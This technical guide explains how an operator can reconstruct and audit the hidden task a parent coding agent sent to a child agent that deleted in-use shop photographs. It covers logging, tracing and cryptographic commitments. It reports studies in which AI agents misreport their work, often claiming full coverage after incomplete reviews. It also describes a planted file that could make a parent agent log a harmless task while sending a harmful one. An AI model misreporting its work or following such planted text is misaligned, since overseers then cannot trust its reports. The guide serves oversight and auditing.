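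Some of the most useful evidence comes from outside the agents. The operator should keep the damaged repository unchanged, a database backup from the same day, and the database's query log if there is one. If that log is complete and contains no query from the child agent, the child never looked in the database, even if it reported that it did. The operator should also record the client version, the model names and the compaction threshold on the first day, for use in a later rerun.

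### Ask the provider while it still has the data

The provider may be able to supply the message itself, which would make most of the inference unnecessary. OpenAI's *Governance* describes the Compliance API, which business customers can use to export records of Codex activity. An export includes the prompts sent to Codex and its responses, along with the user, time and model. It covers work done by users signed in through ChatGPT, but not work done with an API key.

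OpenAI's description doesn't specify whether "prompt text" includes a task that one agent wrote for another. The export might contain only the operator's own request, which the operator already has. It is still worth trying promptly, because OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days and can't recover data after deletion.

It is clearer what Anthropic's customers get. According to Help Net Security's *Security tools can now scan Claude Enterprise chats and uploads* (2026), the feed for Claude Enterprise customers includes the prompts, responses and tool calls from Claude Code sessions. A parent agent in Claude Code delegates through a tool call, so the feed should contain the delegated task. Customers of Anthropic's developer platform get only activity events, without prompts or responses.

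An operator can also ask the provider for the task message and follow-ups in plain text, whatever replaced the shop child's conversation at each compaction, and the exact model version. The request should give the `call_id` of the call that started the child, the child's path, the time and any response ID. OpenAI may refuse, particularly if it encrypts these messages to keep them from customers. The operator can keep working on the other evidence while waiting.

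### Rebuild the tree and order the events

The operator then draws the tree, showing each agent's path, the call that started it and every message addressed to it. In the clean-up this takes a few minutes, because the root started only three children. A larger run may need software. In April 2026 OpenAI merged a change to Codex, described by cassirer-openai (2026) in *[rollout_trace] Trace sessions and multi-agent edges*, that records the links between parents, children, resumed sessions and the messages they exchange. The change came six weeks before the encryption, so a trace from a version released after the encryption may show that a task passed between two agents but not its text.

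A complete tree shows which agents could have instructed the shop child and how many hidden texts the operator has to infer. There is only one if the child received just its first task, and there are more if it received follow-ups.

In the hosted mode, the order of events depends partly on how the client connects. OpenAI explains that over HTTP, a response ends only when every active agent has finished or is waiting for one of the developer's tools. The client then runs all the outstanding calls. If the blog child's search and the shop child's first deletion run in the same batch, their order in the client's log doesn't show which agent decided first. Over a WebSocket, the connection stays open and the client can return each result as soon as it is ready, so the log follows the agents' decisions more closely.

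Records from outside the agents can fill some gaps. The database and the file system record their own timestamps, and the operator can align each with the session log using an event that appears in both, such as a deletion. The resulting order of events can rule out some causes, such as a follow-up message that arrived after the last deletion, but it can't show that an earlier message caused the deletions.

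The operator should also look for any saved result from `list_agents`. OpenAI's sample records contain no such result, so it isn't clear whether the task field in one would be readable.

### List what the child could read besides its task

This list should contain the standing instructions in force that day, the tool descriptions, and the parent's turns that `fork_turns` passed on. In the shop case, the operator would search the list for any mention of the database.

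If the operator's remark about the product photographs is missing from the list, the child could have learned about the database only from a message or the files it opened. If the remark is there, the list can't show whether the child paid attention to it. The list may also have gaps, especially if the parent had already compacted its context and some of what it passed on was ciphertext.

### Read the child's first commands and then its report

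The first commands deserve the closest reading because the child has not yet discovered anything that could change its approach. The operator should look for details that the child couldn't have learned on its own. Suppose its first command searches `shop/storefront-old/partials`. A model might guess a common name like `templates`, but it wouldn't guess this path. If the path appears nowhere in the inherited material, the parent probably included it in the task message.

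Agents often begin by saying what they are going to do, and the operator can usually still read this statement. A sentence like "I'll remove the images that no template refers to" may be the closest the operator can get to the hidden message. It favours A, in which the parent assigned the wrong test, but doesn't rule out B, in which the child mishandled the right one. A child told to check everywhere could write the same sentence if it had already misunderstood the job.

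The final report shows which test the child claimed to have applied by the end. It is weaker evidence of the original task, because follow-ups and compactions may have come in between. The operator can check any actions the report describes against the commands.

### Compare the other children

The parent also wrote the tasks for the blog and documentation children, perhaps within seconds of the shop task, and may well have given all three the same test. Suppose the blog child searched the templates, the text of the posts and the stylesheets before deleting anything. That would be unlikely if the parent had told it to check only the templates, so A would become less likely for the shop child as well.

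If both siblings searched only templates, A becomes more likely, but the evidence is limited because all three children run on the same model. If that model tends to read "anywhere" as "anywhere in the templates", B would produce the same pattern. The documentation child's searches may not help the operator at all, because its section of the site has no database, so the right test and the wrong test would probably produce the same searches.

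### Mark the compactions

The operator should mark every compaction from both the parent's and the child's conversations on the timeline. If the shop child queried the database for the first 475 images and stopped right after a compaction, explanation C, in which compaction lost the test, is by far the best candidate. The operator would still have to check that no follow-up arrived at the same point.

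If, from the beginning, the child searched only the templates, compaction of its own conversation can't be the cause, but an earlier compaction of the parent's conversation still could be.

### Weighing the three explanations

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these findings. Each explanation starts with a prior, its probability before the operator considers a particular finding. The operator then estimates the likelihood, which is how probable the finding would be if that explanation were true. For a finding E, the new probability of A is

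P(A | E) = P(E | A) P(A) / [P(E | A) P(A) + P(E | B) P(B) + P(E | C) P(C)]

The numbers below are illustrative. The priors apply once the operator knows that the child deleted photographs that were in use. They give a mistake by the child a somewhat higher probability than a bad message, in line with the benchmark labels for failures in general. B has to be slightly broader here than in the original example. It covers every way of mishandling a correct test, including a faulty database query or a misread result, because otherwise a search of only the templates would be certain under B.

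| | A: wrong test assigned | B: right test, mishandled | C: right test, lost in compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood that the child searched only the templates | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Probability after this finding | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Likelihood that its report mentions only the templates | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Probability after both findings | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
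| Probability if the narrow search came before the child's first compaction | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 |

For the first finding, the three products of prior and likelihood are 0.27, 0.10 and 0.14, which add up to 0.51. The probability of A is therefore 0.27 divided by 0.51, or 0.53. The operator initially favoured B but now favours A, because a child with the wrong test would nearly always search this way, while a child that mishandled the right test would do so only occasionally.

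The table treats the findings as independent given the explanation. If the operator knew that A was true, knowing what the child searched would not help predict its report. This assumption is doubtful, since a child that searched only the templates will mention only the templates. If the report adds no information, the operator should leave it out, and A ends at 0.73 instead of 0.84.

The calculation also divides all the probability among the explanations on the list. Another possible explanation, D, is that the parent wrote "delete the unused images" and gave no test for "unused". Suppose D gets a prior of 0.3, the other priors shrink in proportion, and D's likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.8. With C excluded, the probability of A falls to 0.47 and that of D is 0.45. The operator can then no longer tell which message the parent wrote, but the probability that the message was at fault has risen to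 0.91. Either way, the next request should define "unused".

### Estimating likelihoods by running the child again

The weakest numbers in the table are the likelihoods, and an operator can replace guesses with counts:

1. Restore the repository and database to their state just before the child started, in a copy cut off from the live site.
2. Start an agent with the same model, client version, tools, standing instructions and inherited turns.
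3. Give it one candidate task, such as "delete every image not referenced in the templates".
4. Record where it searches, what it deletes and what its report mentions.
5. Repeat this many times from the same starting state, and then do the same for each other candidate.

The operator can type the candidate task as the opening request of a new session, so that no parent agent rewords it. But the agent that receives it is then a root agent, and in OpenAI's multi-agent mode a root agent's standing instructions differ slightly from a child agent's.

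Repeated runs are necessary because a model's output varies. If the agent searches only the templates in 18 of 20 runs under one task, the estimated likelihood is 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.97. If it does so in 4 of 20 runs under another, the estimate is 0.2, with an interval of about 0.08 to 0.42. By these estimates, the first task makes the search 4.5 times as likely, but using the ends of the intervals, the ratio could be anywhere from less than 2 to about 12. An operator who never sees the behaviour in 20 runs shouldn't enter a likelihood of zero, since the true rate could be as high as 14%.

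The counts also have to rest on the same assumptions as the priors. The prior for B in the table already assumes that the child deleted photographs in use, so its likelihood of 0.2 is a share of only the failed runs. If the right test goes wrong in only one run out of 20, collecting 20 failures would take about 400 runs. It usually takes less work to start with priors for the tasks themselves, from before anyone knew of the damage, and count how often each task leads to the whole sequence, including the deletions.

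C needs a different set-up, because a short test never triggers compaction. The operator can run the full job, lower the threshold to trigger compaction sooner, or start the agent from a written summary that leaves out the database. Starting from a summary tests what the agent does without that information, but not how often OpenAI's encrypted compaction item loses it.

Reruns are less reliable the more they differ from the original run. The provider may have changed or withdrawn the model since then, in which case the operator would be measuring a different agent. The operator can check for this by rerunning an older job whose task is still readable and comparing the agent's behavior with the log. If the operator doesn't know all of the inherited context, the reruns should cover several plausible versions of it. If the results barely change between versions, the missing context doesn't matter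 much.

More runs don't help distinguish tasks that produce the same behaviour. An agent told to delete "unused" images may search exactly like one told to check the templates. Researchers who infer goals from actions have the same difficulty. Berkovitch (2024), in *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories*, tested whether models could work out a user's goal from recorded actions in apps and on websites. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than people, though both models are now old. Because different wording can describe the same goal, two descriptions counted as a match if they were paraphrases in that particular environment. An operator can use a similar standard and stop trying to distinguish two candidate tasks once they call for the same repair.

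### Asking the agents what the task was

An operator could ask the shop child what it was told to do. As Bolin notes, every new turn's prompt includes the earlier conversation. Unless that conversation has been compacted, the model receives the task again in readable form and can copy it out. It may still paraphrase, leave something out or decline to answer. If it declines, the operator should note the refusal and return to the other evidence rather than try to trick the agent into revealing the text.

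The best recent evidence on agents' accounts of what they did is discouraging. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers then used the tool calls to check which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

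The agent didn't cover every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of full coverage and another 27.5% with a report that didn't disclose the gap. The three GPT-5.6 models, which ran in Codex, gave misleading reports in 90–96% of their incomplete runs, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5. A language model classified the reports, so the exact percentages depend partly on its judgement. The files fitted in every model's context window, so a lack of context space doesn't explain the incomplete coverage.

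Coding agents in ordinary use do somewhat better. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared a sample of 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents with the preceding records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37%. They counted claims that went beyond the evidence as well as claims that contradicted it, so not all the unfaithful claims were false. In a separate set of 339 unfaithful claims, 69% overstated the success of the work.

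One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues said it had repaired a database's start-up routine, but the user then got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent reread its code and found that the routine threw away every database command. The agent found the mistake by checking, so asking an agent to go back to the records is likely to produce a better answer than asking it to remember. The researchers selected such cases because the agent eventually admitted the mistake, so they can't show how often agents admit mistakes.

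An admission may be more reliable than a claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that "I was told to check everywhere and only searched the templates" deserves more weight as the shop child's answer than "I was told to search the templates, and I did", because the admission goes against the usual tendency to make the work look complete.

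None of these three studies tested whether agents can repeat their instructions. Copying a sentence that is still in the prompt should be easier than summarising hours of work, so the error rates may be much lower. An operator can measure the error rate where task messages are still readable, such as in Claude Code or an old Codex session, by asking child agents for their tasks and comparing the answers with the log. The result may not carry over to another model.

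Asking the child to quote the task it was given is more useful than asking "Were you told to check the database?", which introduces the database and may prompt the child to say yes. Asking why it searched only the templates is even less useful, because the child then has to explain the cause of its behavior. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents' stated plans and reasons for using tools were plausible after-the-fact justifications that didn't necessarily determine what happened.

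The parent is worth questioning separately, since its conversation contains the call that started the child. It is a good source for what it sent, but a poor one for what the child did. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In the hosted mode, the operator's question presumably reaches the child only through the root, which may reword it in another encrypted message. The operator should ask each question several times, using a fresh copy of the resumed session each time, so that one answer can't influence the next. If parent and child independently give the same distinctive wording, that is much stronger evidence than either answer alone, unless both could have taken it from context they share.

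After compaction, the child agent's answer is much weaker evidence of the original task, because the model receives only whatever replaced the message. If the replacement doesn't mention the database, questioning the child can't recover that detail. The child may fill the gap with a test that sounds reasonable, and the operator cannot tell which sentences were invented and which were preserved.

The same answer can still help test C, because it shows some of what the child was working from after compaction. Suppose the parent has never compacted and quotes its message as "not referenced anywhere, including the database", while the child, resumed from just after its compaction, says only that it should delete unused images. If the log also shows that the child stopped querying the database after compaction, the operator has good reason to conclude that compaction lost the parent's definition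 of "unused".

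## Keeping a readable record when the task is handed over

Working out the shop child's task afterwards can require database logs and dozens of reruns, and may still produce only a probability. An operator can avoid most of this work by saving the task, which may be a single sentence, when the parent hands it over.

In Codex V2 and in OpenAI's hosted mode, the task never passes through the operator's software as plain text, so recording tools alone save only ciphertext. To keep a readable record, the operator can change the route so that the task passes through their software as plain text, or have the parent agent write a second, readable copy of the task.

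### Delegating through the operator's own program

The surest method is to replace the provider's delegation tool with one that the operator defines, because the task then reaches the operator's program as ordinary text. The operator could leave multi-agent mode off and define a function called `assign_task`, which takes the child's name and the task. A delegation would then work like this:

1. The parent's model calls `assign_task` with the shop task.
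2. The operator's program adds the task to a log and checks that the entry has been saved.
3. The program starts a new session and sends the logged text as the child's first input.
4. When the child finishes, the program returns its answer to the parent as the function's result.

The program should save the task before it starts the child. *netsky 0.1.7*, a program that sends jobs to Codex, records the text of each job, the file it came from, the start and end times, the working folder and the Codex thread ID. But when it starts a Codex thread, it writes this record only after Codex has replied. If such a program crashed while the shop child was deleting photographs, the operator could be left without the record.

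In an example from OpenAI's *Building Consistent Workflows with Codex CLI & Agents SDK*, a designer agent writes a three-sentence brief and hands the task to a game developer agent. Both agents run in one Python program on the human developer's side, so the program can save the brief. Vaughan suggests that operators who want to keep using Codex control it through its app-server, an interface that lets another program run Codex sessions.

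The main drawback is that the operator has to write code for the waiting, interrupting and messaging that OpenAI's servers otherwise handle. This is easiest when the steps are fixed in advance, because the program can then fill in each child agent's task from a template. OpenAI advises against its multi-agent mode for such jobs anyway.

This method fails if the parent can still delegate some other way. A parent that has both `assign_task` and `spawn_agent` may use either. A Codex session started by the operator's program may also start encrypted children of its own, and the log then covers only the top level of the tree. OpenAI suggests a developer message telling the model not to start subagents unless the user asks, but the model can fail to follow it, so switching the feature off is safer where the client and model allow it.

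### Putting the task in a versioned file

The task can also go into a file under version control, with only a reference to it in the message to the child, such as "Do the task in `tasks/shop.md` at commit 3f9c2ab". The repository records the text, its author and the time. The child's command to open the file appears in its readable log, and the child can open the file again after compaction.

If the operator writes the file, the parent doesn't need to reword the request, which removes one common cause of the wrong test (explanation A). If the parent writes it, the operator can at least read it. The reference should include the commit, because a file name alone points to whatever the file contains when the child opens it.

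This requires one commit per task, and the child needs access to the repository. However, the encrypted message can contain more than the reference. "Do the task in `tasks/shop.md`, but skip the database because it's slow" would leave the same file and command in the log as the reference alone.

### Choosing a readable channel

The method that needs the least work is to use a model whose tasks Codex still stores as plain text. In July 2026, Vaughan recommended a separate Codex profile for work that needs an audit trail, with GPT-5.6 Luna as its model:

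```
[profiles.auditable]
model = "gpt-5.6-luna"
```

Codex then writes the complete task to its ordinary session log. Vaughan considers Luna good enough for simple refactoring and generating tests, but notes that it scored only 41.3% on MRCR, a test of retrieving details from long conversations. That is a drawback for a child agent that has to keep track of one condition while it checks 900 images. OpenAI could also end the exception in any update. Claude Code avoids the problem of encrypted tasks, but it deletes transcripts after 30 days, so the operator has to copy them before then.

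Vaughan also recommends a setting that makes Codex ask for approval before it starts a child agent, and says that the approval prompt shows the task before encryption. This is doubtful because, by his own account, OpenAI's servers encrypt the message before Codex receives it, so the prompt should show only ciphertext. The operator can check this with one trial delegation.

### Asking the parent to log each task

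An operator who can't change the route can ask the parent agent to keep a readable copy of the task. Vaughan gives a standing instruction for this in AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that Codex reads. The instruction requires the parent to write the intended task to `.codex/delegation-log.md` before delegating, along with the child's role, a summary and the criteria for success.

This needs no new software and only a little extra output from the model. Asking for the exact message would be better than asking for a summary, which could easily leave out "including the database". The command that writes the entry also appears in the parent's session log, so the text may survive there even if someone deletes the file.

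The parent may omit the entry or record a different message from the one it sends. A hook, which is a command the client runs automatically at certain points, can at least reveal a missing entry. Vaughan's example runs after each delegation call and saves the time, the tool's name and its arguments, but the message in those arguments is ciphertext.

The hook and the parent's log work better together. If the hook has recorded five delegations and the parent has logged four, the times should show which task is missing from the parent's log. By then the child has already started, so comparing the records helps an investigation but doesn't prevent damage. Vaughan's hook writes its file inside the project, where an agent with write access could change it, so the file is better kept in a folder the agents can't reach. If the channel were readable, the same kind of hook would save the whole task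 and the parent's log would be unnecessary.

### Remizov's readable copy

Ignat Remizov's proposal in issue 28058 builds the second copy into Codex itself. He also published a fork, a modified version of Codex's source code, which adds a plain-text field called `task_message` beside the encrypted message. According to Vaughan, it works for new tasks, follow-ups and other messages between agents. It saves the copy in the session history and shows it in the terminal. The operator can choose from three modes:

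| Mode | What the child receives | What the operator's machine stores |
|---|---|---|
| `encrypted` | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| `encrypted_with_audit` | Ciphertext | Ciphertext and a readable copy |
| `plaintext` | Plain text | Plain text |

Vaughan recommends `plaintext` only for development and testing.

OpenAI encrypts the message on its servers, but Vaughan's diagram suggests how a change to the client can still provide a readable copy. The fork changes the tool definitions to make room for the copy, and the parent's model supplies both the copy and the encrypted message. The parent therefore seems to write the task twice, once in a field that OpenAI encrypts and once in one that it doesn't. The parent is less likely to skip a dedicated field than a line in AGENTS.md, but nothing in Vaughan's description guarantees that the two texts match.

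The fork reportedly limits the copy to 8 KiB, or about 1,300 English words. The shop task would take about 100 bytes. A task with pasted code or a long specification could exceed the limit, and an operator should test whether the fork then cuts off the end, where the exceptions to a rule often are.

OpenAI does not appear to have adopted the proposal since a contributor declined it, and as of November 2026, its guide to the hosted mode did not describe a readable copy. Vaughan thinks OpenAI may be waiting for the protocol to settle, because version 0.145.0, released on 21 July, still included work on stabilising V2. This is a guess, and it would explain a delay rather than a refusal. He also gives a setting, `delegation_audit = "encrypted_with_audit"`, that would select the mode in the fork. Adding it to the official version of Codex would presumably do nothing useful.

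Anyone who runs the fork has to merge OpenAI's security fixes into it. The fork could also stop working if OpenAI's servers began to encrypt or reject the extra field.

Other software already combines encrypted delivery with a readable history. TrueWatch describes a product that encrypts the messages between a customer's agent and a central server, as well as the connection that carries them. The server decrypts the messages, stores the history for audits and displays it to users, so the people responsible for the agent can read messages that someone intercepting the traffic can't.

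### Tracing with OpenTelemetry

A run with many agents needs a way to link its records. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what programs do, and its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. All the spans of one run share a trace ID, and each span also names the span that it belongs under. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, running one and executing a tool, among others. A simplified trace of the clean-up might look like this:

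```
invoke_agent root
├── chat gpt-5.6-luna
└── execute_tool assign_task
    └── invoke_agent shop
        ├── chat gpt-5.6-luna
        ├── execute_tool search_files
        └── execute_tool delete_image
```

The `chat` spans are calls to the model. An investigator can start at the deletion and follow the tree up to the call that assigned the job. If the child runs in a separate process, the parent's program has to pass the trace ID along, or the child's spans will form an unconnected trace.

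By default, this tree may contain no text, because capturing content is opt-in, according to TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure. Once the operator switches it on, the conventions provide separate attributes for the standing instructions, the messages sent to the model and the messages it returns. The shop task would then appear twice, in the parent's output as an argument of the tool call and in the child's input. The list of tools available to the agent is a separate opt-in. It is worth switching on because it shows whether the child could have queried the database.

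OpenTelemetry can't decrypt anything, though. If the instrumentation runs in the operator's client and the client receives ciphertext, both copies of the task will be ciphertext.

The conventions are also still changing, and OpenTelemetry lists their status as "Development". Greptime (2026), a database company, explains that version 1.37 replaced a separate event for each message with the present attributes, because long conversations had produced so many events that they were hard to search. An operator who keeps traces for years should record which version produced them, because a search for the current attribute names may miss older tasks.

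### Codex's telemetry and compliance exports

Codex can export its logs in OpenTelemetry's format. In May 2026, OpenAI listed user prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of outside tool servers and network decisions among the events Codex exports. Messages between agents aren't on the list. The sample configuration includes `log_user_prompt = true`, but this setting records what the operator typed, which the operator normally already has.

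OpenAI uses these logs internally to explain security alerts. When monitoring software reports that Codex has done something unusual, an AI agent reads the original request, the tool activity, the approvals and any network blocks, and passes its analysis to the security team. In the case of the 40 photographs, the same evidence would show the operator's request and the deletions, but not the instruction that connected them.

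The compliance export, available to Enterprise and Edu customers, is more promising because it comes from OpenAI's side, though it may leave out tasks that one agent writes for another. Administrators should also check that it covers the work at all. OpenAI forces its own staff to sign in to Codex through ChatGPT and use the company's workspace so that their activity reaches the compliance logs.

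An operator can test the export before relying on it. The operator asks a parent agent to start a child agent, to include the total of 4,816 and 3,577 in the child's task, and to mention that total nowhere else. The child's task is to reply "done". If 8,393 appears in the export as part of the parent's message, the export contains the task text. The operator's prompt gives the two numbers instead of their total so that a search for 8,393 doesn't match the prompt itself. The test is worth repeating with each model the organisation uses.

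### A minimal record

A task record needs only a few fields beyond the text itself. If the operator's own program had started the shop child, its entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "run": "image-cleanup-12",
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:07Z",
  "written_by": "cleanup.py 1.4",
  "call_id": "call_shop_1",
  "parent": "root",
  "child": "shop",
  "kind": "new_task",
  "task": "Delete every image in shop/ that is not referenced in the templates.",
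  "inherited_turns": 0,
  "instructions": "AGENTS.md at 3f9c2ab",
  "tools": ["search_files", "query_products", "delete_image"],
  "model": "gpt-5.6-sol"
}
```

This entry strongly supports explanation A. The parent assigned the wrong test, and the child inherited no conversation that could have corrected it. The child had a tool for querying the products, so a better message could have saved the photographs.

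Each follow-up gets its own entry, with `kind` set to `follow_up`. After the child starts, the program adds another entry with the session ID so an investigator can find the transcript. Compactions need entries too, with the replacement text if it is readable. The `written_by` field shows whether the text came from a program that handled the actual message or from a parent's account of it, which is weaker evidence.

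Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a much fuller format that also covers tool calls, reasoning and system events, and includes signatures. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted for discussion as a possible internet standard, and that version was due to expire in August 2026. An operator who needs records now can start with the short format and convert the records later.

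### Secrets, storage and access

A readable record can expose whatever the parent agent puts in a task, such as a database password. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a toolkit for authorised security testing, maps the files that Codex, Claude Code and two other agents leave on a user's machine. SpecterOps notes that such files are often accessible with the user's ordinary permissions. An intruder who takes over the operator's account may be able to read the task log.

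The best protection is to keep secrets out of tasks, for example by telling the child to use a stored login instead of giving it the password. Software can also mask secrets before it saves a record, but it has to do so everywhere. vsumner (2026) changed an agent program to remove sensitive text from tasks before logging them. An automated review found that the change covered two of the routes for starting a worker but missed another. It is safer to mask the text in the code that writes the log, because every record has to pass through it. eFAILution (2026) does this in *feat(audit): defensive redaction pass on log + manifest writes*, masking secrets in every string as the program saves it.

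Masking can also destroy evidence if the rules are too broad. A rule that removes every long string of letters and digits would protect many passwords, but it might also remove the file names of the 40 photographs.

Some developers prefer not to store the text. *heartbit-core 2026.507.3*, a library for building agents, now saves only metadata in its audit records by default. It used to save complete model responses and tool data, but its developers considered that unsuitable for work under privacy rules. Operators can switch full recording back on, but one who upgrades without noticing the change could discover after an incident that the log has no text. Operators can catch this earlier by checking after each upgrade that the text of a test task still appears in the record.

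Saving only the tasks takes little storage. The shop entry is under a kilobyte, so a thousand delegations of that size a day would add up to less than 400 MB a year. Saving every model input takes much more, because each call repeats the conversation so far. Suppose the shop child's context grows from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens over 475 images, with one model call per image. The average input is then about 105,000 tokens, and the inputs total some 50 million tokens, or around 200 MB at four bytes per token. The conversation itself is only 0.8 MB, so recording each message once avoids nearly all of this duplication.

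The operator also has to decide which staff can read the records, since a task may mention a customer's complaint or an unannounced product. A sensible default is to let the people who run a project read its task records and to give investigators wider access when they need it. Encryption can enforce this if the operator holds the keys. AWS warns against using one key for all messages between agents, because a leak of that key would expose every message. With separate keys for the shop and the payroll system, someone investigating the missing photographs could read the shop's tasks without gaining access to payroll's.

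## Checking that the record matches what the child received

Suppose the operator's log records the shop child's task as "delete every image not referenced anywhere, including the database", and the child deleted 40 product photographs. The log entry then supports explanation B, in which the child mishandled a correct test. But if the parent wrote the entry separately from the message it sent, the message may not have mentioned the database. The fault would then be the parent's (explanation A), and the operator would be repairing the wrong agent.

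The record matches what the child received when the operator's own program passes on the task, because the program logs the same string it sends. The two can differ when the parent agent keeps a delegation log under instructions in AGENTS.md, and in Ignat Remizov's fork of Codex.

### The fork asks the model for a second text

The fork can't copy the message that the child receives, because the client holds it only as ciphertext. According to Vaughan (2026), in *The Encrypted Delegation Problem*, the parent's model writes the readable copy separately, in a required field of the same call. *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions échangées* describes the field as containing the original request in plain text, but the copy is exact only if the model writes the same text both times.

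The fork rejects a call that leaves the field empty, but it can't detect a wrong entry because it can't read the encrypted text to compare it with the field. An entry such as "Remove unused images from the shop" would pass, whatever the parent had told the child.

Most copies are probably accurate, but a parent could shorten a long task when writing it the second time. It could also write two different texts on purpose, for example if a malicious file in the repository contained instructions to send a harmful task and log a harmless one.

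An operator can measure the accidental differences with a test function that has both fields and encrypts neither. If the texts match in all 200 trial delegations, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate of mismatches is below about 1.5%. The trial can't rule out deliberate differences, because a parent following malicious instructions may behave differently from one in a trial.

OpenAI could solve the problem more simply by having its server copy the delivered message into the readable field, since both texts are on its servers in plain text when the model finishes writing the call. But this would give every customer the text that OpenAI probably encrypts to hide from them. A provider that wants to reveal a task only after something has gone wrong needs a different method.

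### Committing to a text without revealing it

A cryptographic commitment lets the provider fix the wording of a task now and reveal it later, and lets the operator detect whether the wording was changed in between. It relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). The same text always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that produce the same one.

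If the provider simply gave the operator a hash of the task, the operator might be able to guess the task. The shop task is one short sentence about images, so a program could hash millions of likely wordings until one matched. To prevent this, the provider picks a random value r, say 32 bytes long, and hashes it together with the task m:

c = H(r, m)

An operator who doesn't know r can no longer test guesses about the task. The provider can't later present a different task m′, because it would need another value r′ for which H(r′, m′) also equals c.

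The provider then signs c together with the ciphertext, the sender, the recipient and the time, so it can't later claim that the operator made up c. If the provider left out the recipient, it could later reveal the blog child's task and pass it off as the shop child's. The provider could misstate the time, but the operator's client can record when c arrived. If that was before the first deletion, the provider can't have chosen the wording in response to the damage.

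All this would add about 100 bytes to each task. The sample items in OpenAI's guide to its hosted mode already contain the sender, the recipient and the ciphertext, but no hash, commitment or signature.

### Opening the commitment after the damage

When the photographs disappear, the check would go like this:

1. The operator sends the provider the ciphertext and the signed record that came with it.
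2. The provider decrypts the ciphertext, which contains r as well as m, and returns both values.
3. The operator computes H(r, m) and compares the result with c.
4. The operator checks the signature with the provider's public key.

The ciphertext contains r, so the provider needs to keep only its decryption key. The method could therefore work for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain.

Suppose the parent wrote "not referenced in the templates", and the provider now claims the parent wrote "not referenced anywhere". The provider has a motive to misreport the text, since its own model wrote the task. The hash of the false text won't match c, and the operator can prove the mismatch to anyone who has the provider's public key.

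A commitment can't force the provider to reveal anything, though, and even a successful check can't show that the provider encrypted the text it committed to, or that it gave that text to the child. If either step went wrong, a software fault would be a more likely cause than fraud. Vaughan cites a bug report in which switching on V2 made every turn fail on some types of account, with an error about encrypted tools. If a similar fault stopped the server from decrypting a task, the child would never see the instruction, even though the commitment to it was valid.

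### Message franking in encrypted chat

Facebook had a similar problem with abuse reports in its end-to-end encrypted messages. It can't read the messages, so when a user reports one, it needs evidence that the accused person really sent it. Its solution is called message franking. Sasaki (2024) presents the protocol with a sender called Alice, and in outline it works as follows:

1. Alice's phone picks a random key, uses it to compute a tag from the message, and encrypts the message and the key together.
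2. Facebook can't read the message, but it can see the tag. It adds a code of its own, computed with a secret key from the tag, the sender, the recipient and the time.
3. The recipient's phone decrypts the message, recomputes the tag and refuses the message if the tags differ.
4. To report the message, the recipient sends Facebook the text, Alice's random key, the tag and Facebook's code, and Facebook recomputes both.

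The tag is a commitment, and Alice's random key serves as r. *Message Franking via Committing Authenticated Encryption* (Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart, 2017) turned this idea into a general kind of encryption. A small part of the ciphertext serves as the commitment, and whoever decrypts the message also gets the value that opens the commitment.

Codex would use the same mathematics with different parties in the roles. The operator would take Facebook's role, carrying a message that it can't read and may later have to check. In a chat, the recipient's phone protects them by rejecting any message with a false tag. In Codex, OpenAI's servers are both Alice and the recipient, so OpenAI would be checking its own tag, which weakens the scheme.

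OpenAI could let the operator make that check by encrypting each task with a separate key and revealing the key on request. The operator would then decrypt the stored ciphertext and see whether it contained the text behind c. This also requires an encryption method that prevents one ciphertext from opening as different texts under different keys. AES-GCM, a fast and very common method, does not prevent this. Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Message Franking*, used that weakness to break the message franking scheme that Facebook used for images and other attachments. An abuser could send an offensive image that the recipient was unable to report. A provider would have to prepare such a ciphertext before it sent the shop task, so the risk for an ordinary job is remote, but researchers have designed encryption methods that rule it out.

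No form of encryption shows what text the server put in the child's prompt. If the child's conversation hasn't been compacted, the operator can get some evidence by asking the child to copy out its task and asking the provider for r alone. If the hash of r and the child's answer equals c, the child almost certainly had the exact text when it answered, though not necessarily when it deleted the photographs. A mismatch proves little, because one changed comma would make the comparison fail. The operator can test the fork's readable copy in the same way, without the provider revealing any text.

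This last uncertainty also exists when an operator's own program sends the task in plain text, because anyone who uses a hosted model trusts the provider to pass the prompt on to the model.

### Keys, auditors and chained logs

The operator could hold a second key. The server would encrypt the task with a fresh key, then encrypt that key twice, once for itself and once for the operator. The operator could then read every task without asking, which is convenient but leaves the provider no secrecy. Key escrow is a compromise in which an outside party holds the second key and releases it only after an incident. Because each task has its own fresh key, releasing the key for the shop's task would not expose any others.

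Some systems deliberately prevent old ciphertext from being decrypted later. In Microsoft's *AGENTMESH WIRE 1.0*, a specification for messages between agents, only the two agents can decrypt a message, each key works once, and someone who steals the current keys can't read past messages. The specification puts audit logging outside the encrypted channel, so an operator who wants a record has to make it before one agent encrypts the message or after the other decrypts it.

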